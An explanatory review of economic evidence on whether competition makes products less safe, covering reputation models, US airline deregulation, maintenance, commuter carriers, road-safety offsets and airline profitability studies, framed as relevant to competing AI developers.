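# Does market competition make products less safe? Evidence from airlines, hospitals and other industries, and how far it applies to AI misalignment

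## Why might competition make a product less safe, or safer?

For more than forty years, economists have studied whether firms that face stronger competition sell less safe products. Most of the evidence comes from airlines and hospitals, where crashes and deaths are well recorded and governments changed the rules of competition at known dates. The question now also matters for companies that compete to sell AI systems, which could be misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers and users did not intend.

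Competition could make a product less safe by driving down prices. Thin margins would then force firms to save money, and the easiest savings are ones customers cannot see, such as delaying an inspection or hiring a pilot with fewer hours. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991) reports that after the US government stopped controlling airline fares and routes in 1978, people who wanted the controls back relied heavily on this argument. Competition could also make a product safer, because a monopolist with a poor safety record keeps many customers who have nowhere else to go, while a firm with rivals can lose them and so spends on safety to protect its sales. Which effect is larger depends mostly on what buyers can find out about safety, and on how much a firm would lose if they learned its product was unsafe.

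### Terms and methods

Economists consider a product safer when its use, by the user or by others, is less likely to cause death, injury or serious damage. In *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, Moses and Savage (1990) consider the probability that a trip ends in an accident, but concede that this single number does not distinguish minor damage from disasters.

Competition is hard to measure. Researchers usually use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms in a market, and read a lower value as more competition. A monopolist with 100% of sales gives 100² = 10,000, and four firms with a quarter each give 4 × 25² = 2,500. The index can mislead. Two airlines that split a route equally have an HHI of 5,000, which looks concentrated. But Savage explains in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, a survey of the theory, that if they offer the same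 safety and service and undercut each other's fares, the fare falls to cost and neither makes a profit.

A buyer learns the quality of an *experience good*, such as a restaurant meal, only after using it. A *credence good* is one whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Safety is closer to a credence good, because a passenger whose flight lands on time learns almost nothing about whether the chance of a crash was one in a million or one in ten million. Savage classes aviation as something people can research before they buy, because crashes are public knowledge, but he grants that any one airline crashes too rarely for recent press coverage to be a reliable guide.

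Some harm falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller, such as residents under a flight path. The people who suffer this *third-party harm* are not customers, so they can't take their business elsewhere.

"Deregulation" is ambiguous in this literature because there are two kinds of regulation. *Economic regulation* is state control of prices, routes and entry into an industry. *Safety regulation* is state standards, inspection and certification that set a minimum level of safety. The American airline reform of 1978 ended the government's control of fares and routes but left safety inspection in place. Moses and Savage write the level of safety as S = f(E, B, C), where E is the economic incentives on firms, B is government surveillance and C is infrastructure such as airports and air traffic control. Economic deregulation changes E. If accidents then become more common, the new incentives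 may be to blame, or the government may have hired too few inspectors for a larger number of firms. We cannot tell which from the accident rate alone.

Much of the evidence rests on two statistical methods. In an *event study*, researchers compare a firm's share price after some news, such as a plane crash, with the price they would expect from the movement of the whole stock market. The difference is investors' estimate of what the event will cost the firm, including future lost sales. It excludes losses that fall on anyone other than the shareholders.

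A *difference-in-differences* study compares the change in a group that a reform affected strongly with the change over the same period in a group it affected less. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2010) applied this method to 162 English hospitals after the National Health Service (NHS) began to offer patients a choice of hospital in 2006. Hospitals with several others nearby could lose more patients under the reform than isolated ones, so the isolated hospitals show roughly what would have happened without it. The method fails if the two groups were already changing differently for some other reason.

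### What keeps an unwatched firm honest

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, give the standard account of why a firm would keep a promise that nobody enforces. Their model leaves out courts and warranties, and assumes that managers maximise wealth and place no value on honesty as such. Before purchase, buyers can tell only whether a product meets some minimum quality. Afterwards they talk to one another at no cost, and the only punishment for cheating is that nobody buys high quality from that firm again. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, reaches a very similar result. The working-paper version, Shapiro (1980), *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, also covers cheating that buyers may fail to notice.

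To work out when a firm will stay honest, suppose it sells one unit per period at a margin *m* above the cost of making it safely. Cutting safety saves *s* per unit. In each period in which the firm cuts safety, there is a chance *d* that buyers find out, after which it never makes another sale. The interest rate per period is *r*.

An honest firm can look forward to *m* in every future period, and such a stream, starting next period, is worth *m*/*r* today. If the firm cuts safety once, it gains *s* now and loses the whole stream with probability *d*. Cutting therefore does not pay so long as

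*s* ≤ *d* × *m* / *r*, which rearranges to *m* ≥ *r* × *s* / *d*.

A firm that plans to cut safety in every period until someone notices faces the same inequality. The *quality premium* is economists' term for the margin a firm would lose if buyers caught it selling lower quality, and *r* × *s* / *d* is the smallest premium that deters the firm from cutting safety. When buyers always discover the lower quality after one period, Shapiro's premium is *r* times the cost saved. If they discover it only some of the time, he divides *r* by the probability that they do. He gives safety features as his example of an attribute that is hard to detect even after purchase.

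With *r* = 5% and *s* = $20, a margin of $1 is enough to keep the firm honest if detection is certain. If *d* is 5%, the firm needs $20. If *d* is 1%, it needs $100, five times what it would save by cheating, because it can expect to cheat for a hundred periods before it is caught. Delay has a similar effect. Shapiro shows that, for low interest rates, a defect that takes ten periods to surface requires roughly ten times the margin of one that surfaces after a single period.

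Competition can make cheating profitable by lowering the margin. Suppose *d* is 5% and the firm earns $25 a unit, more than the $20 it needs to stay honest. A price war then cuts the margin to $12. The firm's future sales are now worth 12/0.05 = $240, so a 5% chance of losing them costs it $12, while cutting safety saves $20. The firm now does better by cheating, though its technology and managers haven't changed. Under perfect competition, price equals average cost, so firms have no margin to lose, and Klein and Leffler conclude that every firm cheats. Buyers foresee this and pay only for minimum quality, so the better product disappears even if they would gladly have paid for it.

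Klein and Leffler argue, however, that quality can survive free competition. Buyers in their basic model know what production costs, so they can work out the lowest price at which a firm would stay honest. They refuse anything cheaper, so undercutting wins no customers. The margin still attracts new firms, but they compete by spending on things they cannot resell, such as a sign, a logo or a fitted carpet, until the margin only just repays the outlay. This money works as collateral because a firm that cheats loses it. In Shapiro's model, a new firm must sell at the price of a minimum-quality product until buyers have seen what it makes, and its later margin repays the early loss. In both models, firms can enter freely and earn no excess profit over their lifetimes, but the margin that keeps them honest survives.

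The effect of competition on safety therefore depends heavily on whether buyers can tell when a price is too low for an honest seller to charge. Klein and Leffler themselves think consumers are generally uncertain about costs. A low fare may come from an airline that skimps on maintenance or from one that is well run, and a passenger who cannot tell which will often take it. Other airlines must then accept lower margins to match the fare.

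Reputation has other weak points. If everyone knows when a firm will close, no profit margin can stop it from cheating in its last period, because it has no later sales to lose. Buyers expect this, so the firm has no future sales to protect in the period before either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first period. An uncertain closing date avoids this problem. Reputation also rewards quality only after a delay. *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (Shapiro, 1982) finds that, because of this delay, sellers who set their quality once and for all choose a lower level than they would if buyers were fully informed.

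Safety regulation lowers *s* in the inequality. If inspectors can enforce a standard that rules out $10 of the $20 saving, the margin needed at *d* = 5% falls from $20 to $10. Shapiro derives the general result that a higher minimum standard lowers the premium on every product above it but hurts buyers who would have preferred something cheaper and worse. Firms under strict inspection can therefore stay honest on thinner margins, which is one reason deregulating fares need not lead to more crashes.

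### Who sets the price

Reputation affects whether a firm delivers the safety it promised. How much safety it promises depends a good deal on whether it can set its own price.

Under *fixed-price competition*, a regulator sets the price and firms can attract customers only through quality. Medicare, the American public insurance programme for the elderly, pays hospitals this way, and so has the NHS since its reform. In theory, competition then raises quality as long as the price exceeds *marginal cost*, the cost of treating one more patient. Suppose the regulator pays $10,000 for an operation and one more patient costs the hospital $8,000. Each patient it wins from a rival is worth $2,000, so it hires better staff to attract more patients, and the rival responds. Gaynor and colleagues describe this continuing until profits are zero. At a price of $7,000, every extra patient would bring a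 loss, and no hospital would want a reputation for quality. In *What Do We Know About Competition and Quality in Health Care Markets?*, Gaynor (2006) regards the theory as clear that competition raises quality when prices are fixed above marginal cost, but adds that society as a whole may or may not gain, since rivals can spend more on quality than it is worth.

The incentive to compete is strongest where the margin is large and customers respond readily. Colla, Bynum and colleagues (2018), in *Hospital Competition, Quality, and Expenditures in the US Medicare Population*, point out that most studies of hospital competition look at heart attacks, which are profitable to treat in the United States, but that an ambulance usually takes the patient to the closest or affiliated hospital. Because these patients usually don't choose their hospital, hospitals have little reason to compete for them.

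Fixed prices also encourage firms to compete on the qualities that customers notice, which may not include safety. Airline passengers can compare timetables and legroom far more easily than maintenance. When an airline spends more on every trip, on meals for instance, its profit margin shrinks, which weakens its incentive to protect its reputation.

When firms set both price and quality, theory gives no general answer. Competition makes buyers more responsive to price, which shrinks the margin and with it the profit on each customer whom better quality would attract. It may also make buyers more responsive to quality, so that each improvement attracts more of them. The balance shows up in the choice of a firm that maximises profit:

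spending on quality per unit / price = quality elasticity of demand / price elasticity of demand.

The quality elasticity is the percentage by which sales rise when quality rises by 1%, and the price elasticity is the percentage by which they fall when the price rises by 1%. (The formula assumes that each further step in quality adds the same amount to unit cost.)

Suppose a product costs $50 to make before any spending on quality, and demand for it has a price elasticity of 2 and a quality elasticity of 0.5. The most profitable price is $200, of which $50 goes on quality. Now suppose new rivals double the price elasticity to 4. If the quality elasticity also doubles, to 1, the price falls to $100 and spending on quality to $25. If it quadruples, to 2, the price stays at $200 and spending on quality rises to $100. The same increase in price elasticity can therefore halve or double spending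 on quality, depending on how much the quality elasticity rises. Buyers who cannot observe safety hardly respond to it however many firms there are, so for them competition raises the price elasticity and leaves the quality elasticity near zero. This is the main condition under which the pessimistic prediction, that competition makes products less safe, holds.

Rivals might also choose to offer different levels of safety. Savage considers two airlines whose passengers value safety differently. Both airlines earn more if one sells high safety at a high fare and the other sells less safety at a low fare, because the difference weakens price competition between them. This requires the most cautious passengers to value safety roughly twice as much as the least cautious, and all passengers to be able to tell which airline is safer. Savage doubts that they can, and this is a large part of his explanation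 for why mainstream airlines have such similar safety records.

### From low profits to low safety

A solvent firm would not cut safety to zero even if buyers could not tell how safe its product was, because accidents cost it money directly. An airline that has a crash loses an aircraft, pays compensation and faces higher insurance premiums. Savage adds these expected costs to the cost of prevention and finds the level of safety at which the total is lowest. At that level, one more dollar of prevention saves exactly one dollar of expected crash costs. Cutting safety further would lose the airline money, so if passengers could not tell at all which airlines were safer, a race to the bottom would end there.

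A firm with little money has a weaker financial incentive to prevent accidents. Under *limited liability*, a company's owners can lose only what they have put into it. If an accident would do $500 million of harm, and a $1 million inspection programme would lower its probability by one percentage point, the programme prevents $5 million of expected harm. A firm that would have to pay for all the harm buys the programme. A firm with assets of $50 million can lose only that amount, so the programme is worth just $500,000 to it, and it doesn't buy it. Economists call such a firm *judgment-proof* because it cannot pay for all the harm it causes, so liability does not fully deter it. Competition can add to this problem because years of thin profits leave a firm with less to lose. Insurance could restore the incentive if each firm's premium depended on its own safety record, but Moses and Savage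 report that airline insurers usually set premiums by the performance of the whole industry.

Managers may cut prevention even when they are not gambling on bankruptcy. Prevention costs money now, while the accidents it prevents would happen at unknown future dates. Savage notes that even a very careless airline may go several years before its crash rate visibly rises. A firm that cannot borrow pays for maintenance out of current earnings, and when those run short it postpones what it can, hoping to last until business improves. In the inequality above, the shortage of cash raises *r*. If a company has to find cash at 25% instead of 5%, the margin needed at *d* = 5% rises from $20 to $100, just as its actual margin is shrinking.

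These are all possible links between poor finances and poor safety, but Rose adds that none of the models implies the link must exist. Large airlines may have easier access to capital, and government inspectors may watch them more closely, which would leave them less room to cut safety whatever their profits. She therefore looks at accident records to see whether the link exists.

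## Did US airlines become less safe after deregulation?

Until 1978, the federal Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American cities and what they could charge. *Airline Safety After Deregulation* (Oster, 2012) explains that the board rarely let a second airline onto a route and based fares loosely on average cost. The board also made airlines keep flying to small towns at a loss and let almost no new companies into scheduled interstate service. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 phased out these powers, and the board closed in 1985. Safety regulation stayed with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

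However, the FAA also inspected airlines less. Moses and Savage report that the number of large jet airlines rose from 60 in 1978 to 148 in 1985, while FAA staff numbers fell until 1984. Inspectors per airline fell from 4 to 1.5. The FAA admitted that its inspectors were so busy certifying new operators that routine inspection was "mostly left undone". Airlines therefore faced more price competition and less supervision at the same time, so if they were tempted to cut safety, the effect should have been easier to see in the accident record.

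### The critics' case and the accident trend

John Nance argued in *Blind Trust* (1986) that deregulation pushed airlines to spend less on safety and let inexperienced new companies into the industry. In *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate* (1991), McKenzie, a defender of deregulation, quotes the lawyer Paul Stephen Dempsey, who blamed "intense price competition" for "a deleterious effect upon carrier safety".

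The critics had some evidence from inside the industry. Savage (1999), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, describes a 1986 survey by the pilots' union. About half the pilots thought their airline had put off maintenance on too many parts of their aircraft. Ten percent said their airline frequently pressed them to fly without equipment that the rules required, and another 40% said it sometimes did. Savage concedes that the union was not neutral, but pilots know more than passengers about the state of the aircraft.

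Dempsey also pointed to near misses in the air, which rose from 311 in 1982 to 1,058 in 1987. McKenzie replied that these counts depend heavily on pilots' willingness to report. The FAA used to give pilots who reported a near miss immunity from penalties, and when it ended that immunity, reports fell by 83% in a year. By 1990 the count had fallen to 456, lower than in 1978.

Accidents are harder to leave unreported, and Rose found no clear rise in the accident rate after deregulation. She fitted a trend to large US airlines' accidents per million departures from 1955 to 1977 and extended it to later years. The later rates were close to the trend. A regression that allowed the rate to jump or change direction after 1978 showed neither effect. Rates in 1987–90 were slightly above the trend, but four years were too few to distinguish bad luck from a real increase in risk, and Rose doubted that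 deregulation was to blame for a problem that appeared ten years later.

Savage later extended the data to 1996. He too found no effect of deregulation in a regression of this kind. But when he fitted the trend to 1960–78 alone and projected it forward, the accident rate ended up well above the projection, because it had stopped falling in about 1980. Deaths per passenger mile stayed on their trend until five very deadly crashes in 1994–96. That measure makes the airlines' safety record look somewhat better than it was, because the average journey grew from 825 to 990 miles and most of the danger is in take-off and landing.

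The choice of starting year probably explains part of the difference between the two projections. Accidents per departure fell by only 0.4% a year in the 1950s, but by 5.6% a year in the 1960s and 8.2% in the 1970s. A line that starts in 1960 leaves out the slow decade and so falls more steeply. Extending it also assumes that the gains from jet engines and modern air traffic control would have continued indefinitely. Savage attributes the plateau to technology, since airlines in 1996 still flew many of the same Boeing 727s and DC-9s under much the same traffic control system. He calls it "a stretch" to say that deregulation caused the plateau. That seems right, although the accident trend cannot rule out a modest effect from deregulation.

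### Were the new airlines more dangerous?

Industry totals could also hide a small group of dangerous new airlines. Barnett and Higgins (1989), in *Airline Safety*, measured the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would die. They counted a crash that killed everyone aboard as 1 and one that killed half the passengers as 0.5, then divided the total by the number of flights.

On US domestic jets, this risk fell from 1 in 2.5 million flights in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86, according to Rose's account of Barnett and Higgins's figures. For airlines that already existed in 1978, the risk in the later period was 1 in 11.8 million. But the 19 jet airlines that entered the market after deregulation had a combined risk of 1 in 870,000, about fourteen times that of the existing airlines. Barnett and Higgins give a figure of twelve in their own summary, which compares the newcomers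 with the largest established airlines. Rose's figures imply that the newcomers made about 5% of the flights and accounted for about 40% of the risk. Barnett and Higgins conclude that the newcomers offset nearly half of the recent progress in safety.

That conclusion rests on three crashes, listed in a thesis by Higgins (1987) that is also called *Airline Safety*. In January 1982 an Air Florida crash in Washington killed 70 of 74 passengers, and a World Airways accident killed 2 of 196. In 1985 a Midwest Express crash killed all 31 passengers. On the death-risk measure, the three add up to 0.95 + 0.01 + 1 = 1.96, over roughly 1.7 million flights. Without the Midwest Express crash, the newcomers' risk would have halved to about 1 in 1.8 million, still more than six times the established airlines' risk.

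McKenzie objects that Barnett and Higgins assume the established airlines would have been just as safe without deregulation. He argues that those airlines flew far more after 1978 and that the extra experience may have made them safer. He adds that the board was already loosening its controls in the 1970s and might have let some newcomers in anyway. Both points are reasonable, but neither is a reason to think that the newcomers were as safe as the older airlines.

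Studies that count all accidents, rather than deaths, find little or no difference:

- Oster and Zorn (1987), in *Deregulation's Impact On Airline Safety*, compared the "trunks", the big airlines that had dominated interstate travel since 1938, with jet airlines that deregulation had let into the interstate market. In 1979–85 the trunks had 2.38 accidents per million departures and the newcomers 3.31, a difference that could easily be chance.
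- Kanafani and Keeler, whose work Rose and Savage both describe, studied 25 new airlines in 1982–85. They found no significant difference in accidents or FAA inspection ratings, and weak evidence that new airlines spent relatively more on maintenance.
- Evans, whose work Rose also describes, covered 105 airlines over 1971–87. After adjusting for other differences between airlines, he estimated that the newcomers' accident rate was less than half that of established ones, perhaps because the FAA watched newly certified airlines more closely.

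These results are compatible with Barnett and Higgins's because most accidents kill nobody. A passenger breaking a leg in turbulence counts as one accident, and so does a crash with no survivors. A new airline could have a normal number of minor accidents but more fatal ones than expected. Oster and Zorn's rates imply that their newcomers had eleven accidents in seven years, three of them fatal. At the older airlines' rate, they would have had about one fatal accident. Rose's own regressions fit this pattern, since airlines with more flying experience had fewer fatal accidents but almost as many accidents overall. The difference could also be due to chance, because three fatal accidents are too few to rule it out.

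The answer also depends on which airlines count as new. World Airways, for example, had flown charters for years before 1978. Oster therefore separates former charter and intrastate airlines, which had 0.50 fatal accidents per million departures, from completely new airlines, which had 1.49. The older interstate airlines had 0.22. But he counts Air Florida as completely new, although Higgins lists it as an intrastate airline from before deregulation. Moving Air Florida's one crash to the other group would roughly reverse the ranking of the two groups.

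Evidence from the 1990s is based on more events. Savage found that new jet airlines had 7.59 accidents and lesser incidents per 100,000 departures in 1991–95, compared with 5.05 at established ones, but their pilots committed fewer recorded violations. Overall, new airlines were probably somewhat less safe. They made only about 2% of departures, so Savage estimates that their extra risk caused 1.3 deaths a year.

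### Did airlines cut maintenance?

If price competition had led airlines to neglect their aircraft, more accidents should have started with equipment failures. Oster and Zorn tested this by sorting accidents by the event that started them. They covered the trunk airlines and the "local service" airlines, smaller carriers the government had licensed from 1944 to serve small towns.

| What began the accident | 1970–78 (per million departures) | 1979–85 (per million departures) | Change |
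|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment failure | 1.49 | 0.43 | −71% |
| Seatbelt not fastened | 1.49 | 0.68 | −54% |
| Weather | 0.82 | 0.33 | −60% |
| Pilot error | 0.54 | 0.21 | −61% |
| Air traffic control | 0.26 | 0.11 | −58% |
| Ground crew error | 0.23 | 0.11 | −52% |
| Private aircraft nearby | 0.10 | 0.04 | −60% |
| Other | 0.39 | 0.50 | +28% |
| All accidents | 5.28 | 2.42 | −54% |

Accidents caused by equipment failure fell faster than those from any other cause, the opposite of what critics predicted. Pilot-error accidents fell about as fast as weather accidents, so there is no sign that airlines lowered their standards in the cockpit. Nine recent accidents were classed as "other" because investigators had not yet reported on them, but even if all nine had been equipment failures, the rate of equipment-failure accidents would still have roughly halved. A more serious weakness is that Oster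 and Zorn did not separate failures caused by bad maintenance from those caused by bad luck or old designs, so better aircraft could have hidden some decline in maintenance.

Kennet (1993), in *Did Deregulation Affect Aircraft Engine Maintenance?*, studied the histories of individual Pratt & Whitney engines. Airlines ran their engines for significantly more hours between major overhauls after deregulation, and the increase remained when he controlled for other influences on the timing. But engines did not shut down in flight more often as a result.

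Kennet (1994), *A structural model of aircraft engine maintenance*, argues that competition taught airlines to time overhauls better. It models an airline that compares the cost of an overhaul now with the expected cost of flying on and risking a failure. In a sample of 42 engines, the model could not explain when airlines did overhauls before deregulation, but it fitted their behaviour afterwards. Regulated airlines may have overhauled engines more often than safety required, because fares based on average cost gave them little reason to economise. The maintenance delays that pilots complained about could therefore have put passengers at risk or merely cut work that did little good, and the amount of maintenance alone cannot settle which. However, the sample is small, and it would not reveal neglect that does not stop engines.

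### Commuter airlines in small towns

Many jet airlines stopped serving small towns once the board could no longer make them do so. Commuter airlines, which flew mostly small propeller aircraft, replaced them. This appeared to make flying less safe, because commuter airlines had 1.27 passenger deaths per million boardings in 1979–85, compared with 0.38 on trunk airlines, according to Oster and Zorn.

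The gap is much smaller when the comparison reflects the routes where commuter airlines replaced jets. The twenty largest commuter airlines made most of these replacements, and their rate was 0.67. They also made fewer stops, each of which adds a landing and take-off. On 60 routes that changed hands, the average number of intermediate stops fell from 0.59 to 0.30, so the average trip went from 1.59 flights to 1.30. Rose multiplies the trunks' rate of 0.38 by 1.59 and the large commuters' 0.67 by 1.30, which gives 0.60 deaths per million trips by jet and 0.87 by commuter aircraft. That is an increase of 45%, while the raw figures suggested that the rate more than tripled.

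Oster and Zorn are more optimistic because local service airlines had flown 45 of the 60 routes, and those airlines' death rate in 1970–78 was 0.65, about the same as the large commuters' later rate. But the local airlines' rate fell to 0.01 in 1979–85. Passengers who kept their local jet service died at a much lower rate than those who lost it, though luck must partly explain a rate as low as 0.01.

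Commuter airlines became much safer after 1978, but little of the improvement was due to competition. That year the FAA tightened their safety rules on pilot qualifications, training, maintenance and onboard equipment. Oster notes that this effort had begun in the early 1970s and was unrelated to deregulation. The death rate at the twenty largest commuter airlines barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.67, probably because they already met most of the new requirements. It fell from 3.27 to 1.21 at the airlines ranked 21st to 50th, and from 13.32 to 4.08 at the smallest.

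Safety improved most where the rules required the largest changes, as one would expect if the rules were responsible. But they were probably not the only cause, because many of them did not apply to aircraft with nine or fewer seats, which the smallest airlines were most likely to fly. Savage gives more weight to new aircraft. In 1978 about three-quarters of the commuter fleet had piston engines, and by 1994 about the same share had turboprops, which are more reliable. Growth in traffic helped pay for the new aircraft, so deregulation may have indirectly made commuter flying safer.

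### Lives saved on the roads

Deregulation also made flying cheaper, and some of the new passengers would otherwise have driven, which is far more dangerous. McKenzie and the economist John Warner estimated this effect by using prices, incomes and other factors to predict how much Americans would drive each year, then attributing the unexplained drop after 1978 to airline deregulation. They concluded that deregulation reduced car travel by almost 4%, saving about 1,700 lives a year.

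Rose finds this estimate implausibly large. It implies 43 billion fewer car miles a year, or 86 billion fewer passenger miles if each car carried two people. Yet airline traffic grew by only about 70 billion passenger miles between 1975 and 1980, and by 140 billion between 1975 and 1985. Most of the growth in flying would have had to come from people switching from driving, rather than from people travelling more. Moses and Savage add that the oil shocks of the 1970s may have caused some of the change in driving that the estimate attributes to airlines.

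Other methods give smaller numbers. McKenzie also made a cautious estimate of 27 lives saved a year, using an FAA assumption that only 5% of additional air travel replaced family car trips. Savage estimated 200 to 300, using a model of how car travel responds to air fares and the number of flights. He compares this with 9 to 12 additional deaths a year in the air, of which five to eight come from the switch to commuter aircraft and most of the rest from airlines in financial trouble.

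Even the lowest estimate of road deaths avoided is more than twice the highest estimate of deaths in the air, so deregulation very probably saved lives overall. It did so because lower fares led people to fly instead of drive, which did not make the airlines themselves more careful. In an industry whose customers were not switching from something more dangerous, there would be no such benefit to offset a loss of safety.

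### The record since

Some critics argued that airlines had built up a safety margin before 1978 by training pilots and maintaining aircraft beyond the legal minimum. They said airlines were now using up that margin and the crashes would come later. The early studies could not test this argument. A presidential commission found no evidence for it in 1988, but ten years may have been too short for the damage to appear.

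The safety record of the decades since is much harder to reconcile with the idea that airlines were relying on safety investments made before 1978. In 2012, Oster found that all types of accident had become rarer in every part of commercial aviation. He mainly credits better pilot training and better equipment, such as systems that warn pilots of a collision or of rising ground. In February 2009, a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, killing 50 people. For almost sixteen years after that, no crash of a scheduled US airline flight in an aircraft with ten or more seats killed more than one passenger. That period ended in January 2025, when a regional jet flying for American Airlines collided with an Army helicopter in Washington and 67 people died. The benefits of investments made before 1978 should have run out long before 2009.

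## Do airlines cut safety when profits fall?

US airlines kept getting safer after 1978, but the industry lost money overall in the three decades that followed. Dao's *The invisible costs of competition* cites figures from the economist Severin Borenstein showing that the industry lost $10 billion in the decade after 1979, made $5 billion in the 1990s and lost $54 billion in the 2000s. If losses lead airlines to neglect safety, competition could have made flying more dangerous than it would otherwise have been, even while better technology made it safer overall.

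An airline in financial trouble does not always gain by cutting safety, although limited liability protects its owners from the full cost of a crash. Rose (1987), in *Financial Influences on Airline Safety*, points out that failing airlines usually merge with a rival or sell themselves to one, and a crash would lower the price a buyer would pay. Pilots and flight attendants also have strong reasons to resist cuts, since they fly far more than any passenger. In that early paper, she found no link between the industry's profits and its accident rate, and only weak evidence of a link between profits and accidents at 31 individual airlines.

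### How Rose tested the link

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, extended the test to 35 large scheduled passenger airlines over 1957–86. The main difficulty was that accidents are rare. The average airline in her data had 1.35 a year, counting every event that killed or seriously injured someone or substantially damaged the aircraft. She therefore assumed that the number of accidents follows a *Poisson distribution*, which gives the probability of each possible number of rare, independent events, given their average number. An airline averaging 1.35 accidents a year would, by chance alone, have none in about 26% of years and four or more in about 5%.

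Rose's model of the expected number is

expected accidents = departures × exp(*a* + *b* × last year's operating margin + other factors).

The *operating margin* is profit before interest and tax, as a share of revenue. The exponential keeps the predicted accident rate above zero and makes *b* easy to interpret. If *b* is −1, an extra percentage point of margin goes with about 1% fewer accidents. The other factors include the airline's average flight length, accumulated flying experience, share of international flights and whether it was based in Alaska, where accident rates were about three and a half times as high. Rose also gives each year its own effect, to separate the effect of profits from that of progress in aircraft technology.

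She uses last year's margin because accidents reduce profits. An airline that has a crash this year pays for repairs and loses passengers, so its profits fall that year even if it wasn't already short of money. She also uses it because cuts to maintenance or training take time to cause accidents.

Rose estimates *b* at −0.969, with a standard error of 0.537. A rise of 7.6 percentage points in the margin (one standard deviation in her data) is therefore associated with a 7.4% lower accident rate. For an airline with the average accident rate of 1981–86, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is imprecise. If profits had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this far from zero about 7% of the time. For the same rise in margin, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 15% reduction in accidents to an increase of about half a percent.

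The effect is also small compared with the general improvement in safety. When Rose replaces the separate year effects with a steady trend, the accident rate falls by about 7% a year, so a drop of 7.6 points in an airline's margin would set the airline's safety back by roughly one year of normal progress. That would be very hard to see in the industry's accident trend.

A sceptic could reply that good managers are better at both making profits and preventing accidents. Suppose one airline averages a 10% margin and two accidents per million departures, while a badly run rival averages 2% and four accidents. Comparing the two would suggest that higher profits make airlines safer, even if neither airline's accident rate changed when its profits did.

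Rose tests whether differences in management between airlines explain the link between low profits and accidents. She uses *carrier fixed effects*, which compare each airline only with its own average, to see whether an airline has more accidents after its worse years than after its better ones. If management differences explained the whole link, it should disappear in this comparison. Instead, the estimated effect became larger and more precise. The result also counts against the idea that some airlines earn more because of a long-standing reputation for safety. It does not rule out causes that change within an airline, such as new managers or an expansion that went badly, which could reduce profits one year and cause accidents the next. Savage still sees a "chicken and egg" problem in this research.

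### Small and large airlines

Rose then let the effect vary with airline size. She also ran the test on incidents, meaning hazards that did not end in death, serious injury or substantial damage. The table gives the approximate change associated with one extra percentage point of margin. Both columns include carrier fixed effects.

| Departures per year | Accidents, 1957–86 | Reported incidents, 1981–86 |
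|---|---|---|
| Under 75,000 | −2.8% | −4.2% |
| 75,000 to 225,000 | −1.8% | −2.7% |
| Over 225,000 | −0.7% (could be chance) | +0.7% |

The differences between the groups in accidents could be due to chance. The evidence from incidents is much clearer because they were almost thirty times as common, and the differences in incidents are far too large to be due to chance. Even the "small" airlines were among the bigger companies in the industry, since Rose had to leave out commuter airlines.

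Airlines report many of the incidents themselves, which is a serious weakness in the incident figures. International flights had only 1–5% as many reported incidents as comparable domestic flights, and Rose thinks missing reports probably explain at least part of that gap. If airlines in financial trouble report fewer of their incidents, they would look safer than they are, so under-reporting cannot explain why small and medium airlines had more reported incidents when profits were lower. It might explain why the largest six, which included American, Delta and United, showed the opposite pattern, if the profitable ones reported more thoroughly. Rose has no data that could separate better reporting from more frequent hazards.

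She also can't explain why profits matter. If a shortage of cash were the reason, airlines with more *working capital* (short-term assets minus short-term debts) should have had fewer incidents. That was true of medium-sized airlines, but small and large airlines with more working capital had more incidents. The weak effect of profits at the largest airlines would be consistent with their easier borrowing and closer inspection, mentioned earlier.

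### Do other studies agree?

Earlier studies found little support for a link between airlines' finances and their safety. Graham and Bowes (1979) studied accidents, maintenance spending and service complaints, and Golbe (1986) studied accidents and profits, both using data from before deregulation. Rose attributes their weak results to small samples. When she split her own data into the ten years before deregulation and the years after it, the estimated effect of profits on accidents stayed negative in both periods, but its standard error doubled, which is enough to hide an effect of the size she found. The negative estimate for the earlier period also suggests that low profits could affect safety even without free competition.

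Most later studies of American airlines agree with Rose. Evans's study of new and established airlines got almost the same estimate with less precision, though it used the current year's margin, which accidents can affect. Raghavan and Rhoades (2005) studied 12 major and 18 regional airlines over 1980–2002. According to Savage, they found more accidents at less profitable airlines, with a weak effect among the regionals and no significant effect among the majors. Noronha and Singal (2004) used bond ratings, which measure how likely a company is to repay its debts, and found more accidents at financially weaker airlines. These studies cover some of the same airlines and years, so they are not fully independent.

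The main contrary result comes from Canada. Dionne and colleagues (1997) followed 120 airlines every quarter from 1976 to 1987, before Canada deregulated. They found no link between profit margins and accidents at large airlines, but at smaller ones higher margins were associated with more accidents. A likely reason is that skipping maintenance cuts operating costs, which raises an airline's margin immediately but leads to more accidents later. This fits their finding that small airlines that spent more on maintenance had fewer accidents. The same problem could make the effect of low profits look smaller than it is in Rose's study.

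The results on debt are easier to reconcile with theory. Small airlines with more debt relative to equity were safer, as long as their equity was positive. But airlines that owed more than they owned had worse safety records than solvent ones. This is roughly what one would expect if safety suffers once owners have nothing left to lose, although theory does not obviously explain why moderate debt would go with greater safety.

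Peter Madsen, of Brigham Young University, studied 133 US airlines over 1990–2007 and measured how far each airline's profits were from a target based on its own recent performance. BYU reports that accidents were most likely when profits were very close to the target, and that the risk fell by 7% for every 10% deviation in either direction. The pattern held for both the 915 accidents and the 5,829 incidents in the data. Madsen argues that researchers have been wrong to look for a linear relationship between profits and safety. He doubts that managers consciously trade safety for profit, and thinks people take more risks when a goal is within reach, often without noticing.

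This seems to conflict with the idea that the airlines in the worst financial trouble are the most dangerous. But Madsen compares an airline's profits with its own recent profits, so a company that loses money every year can still be close to its target. If he is right, falling profits raise the risk at an airline that was beating its target and lower it at one that was already missing it. A straight-line estimate such as Rose's would average the two effects, which might be one reason why results differ between samples. Competition that reduced every airline's profits would then make some airlines less safe and others safer, at least until they lowered their targets.

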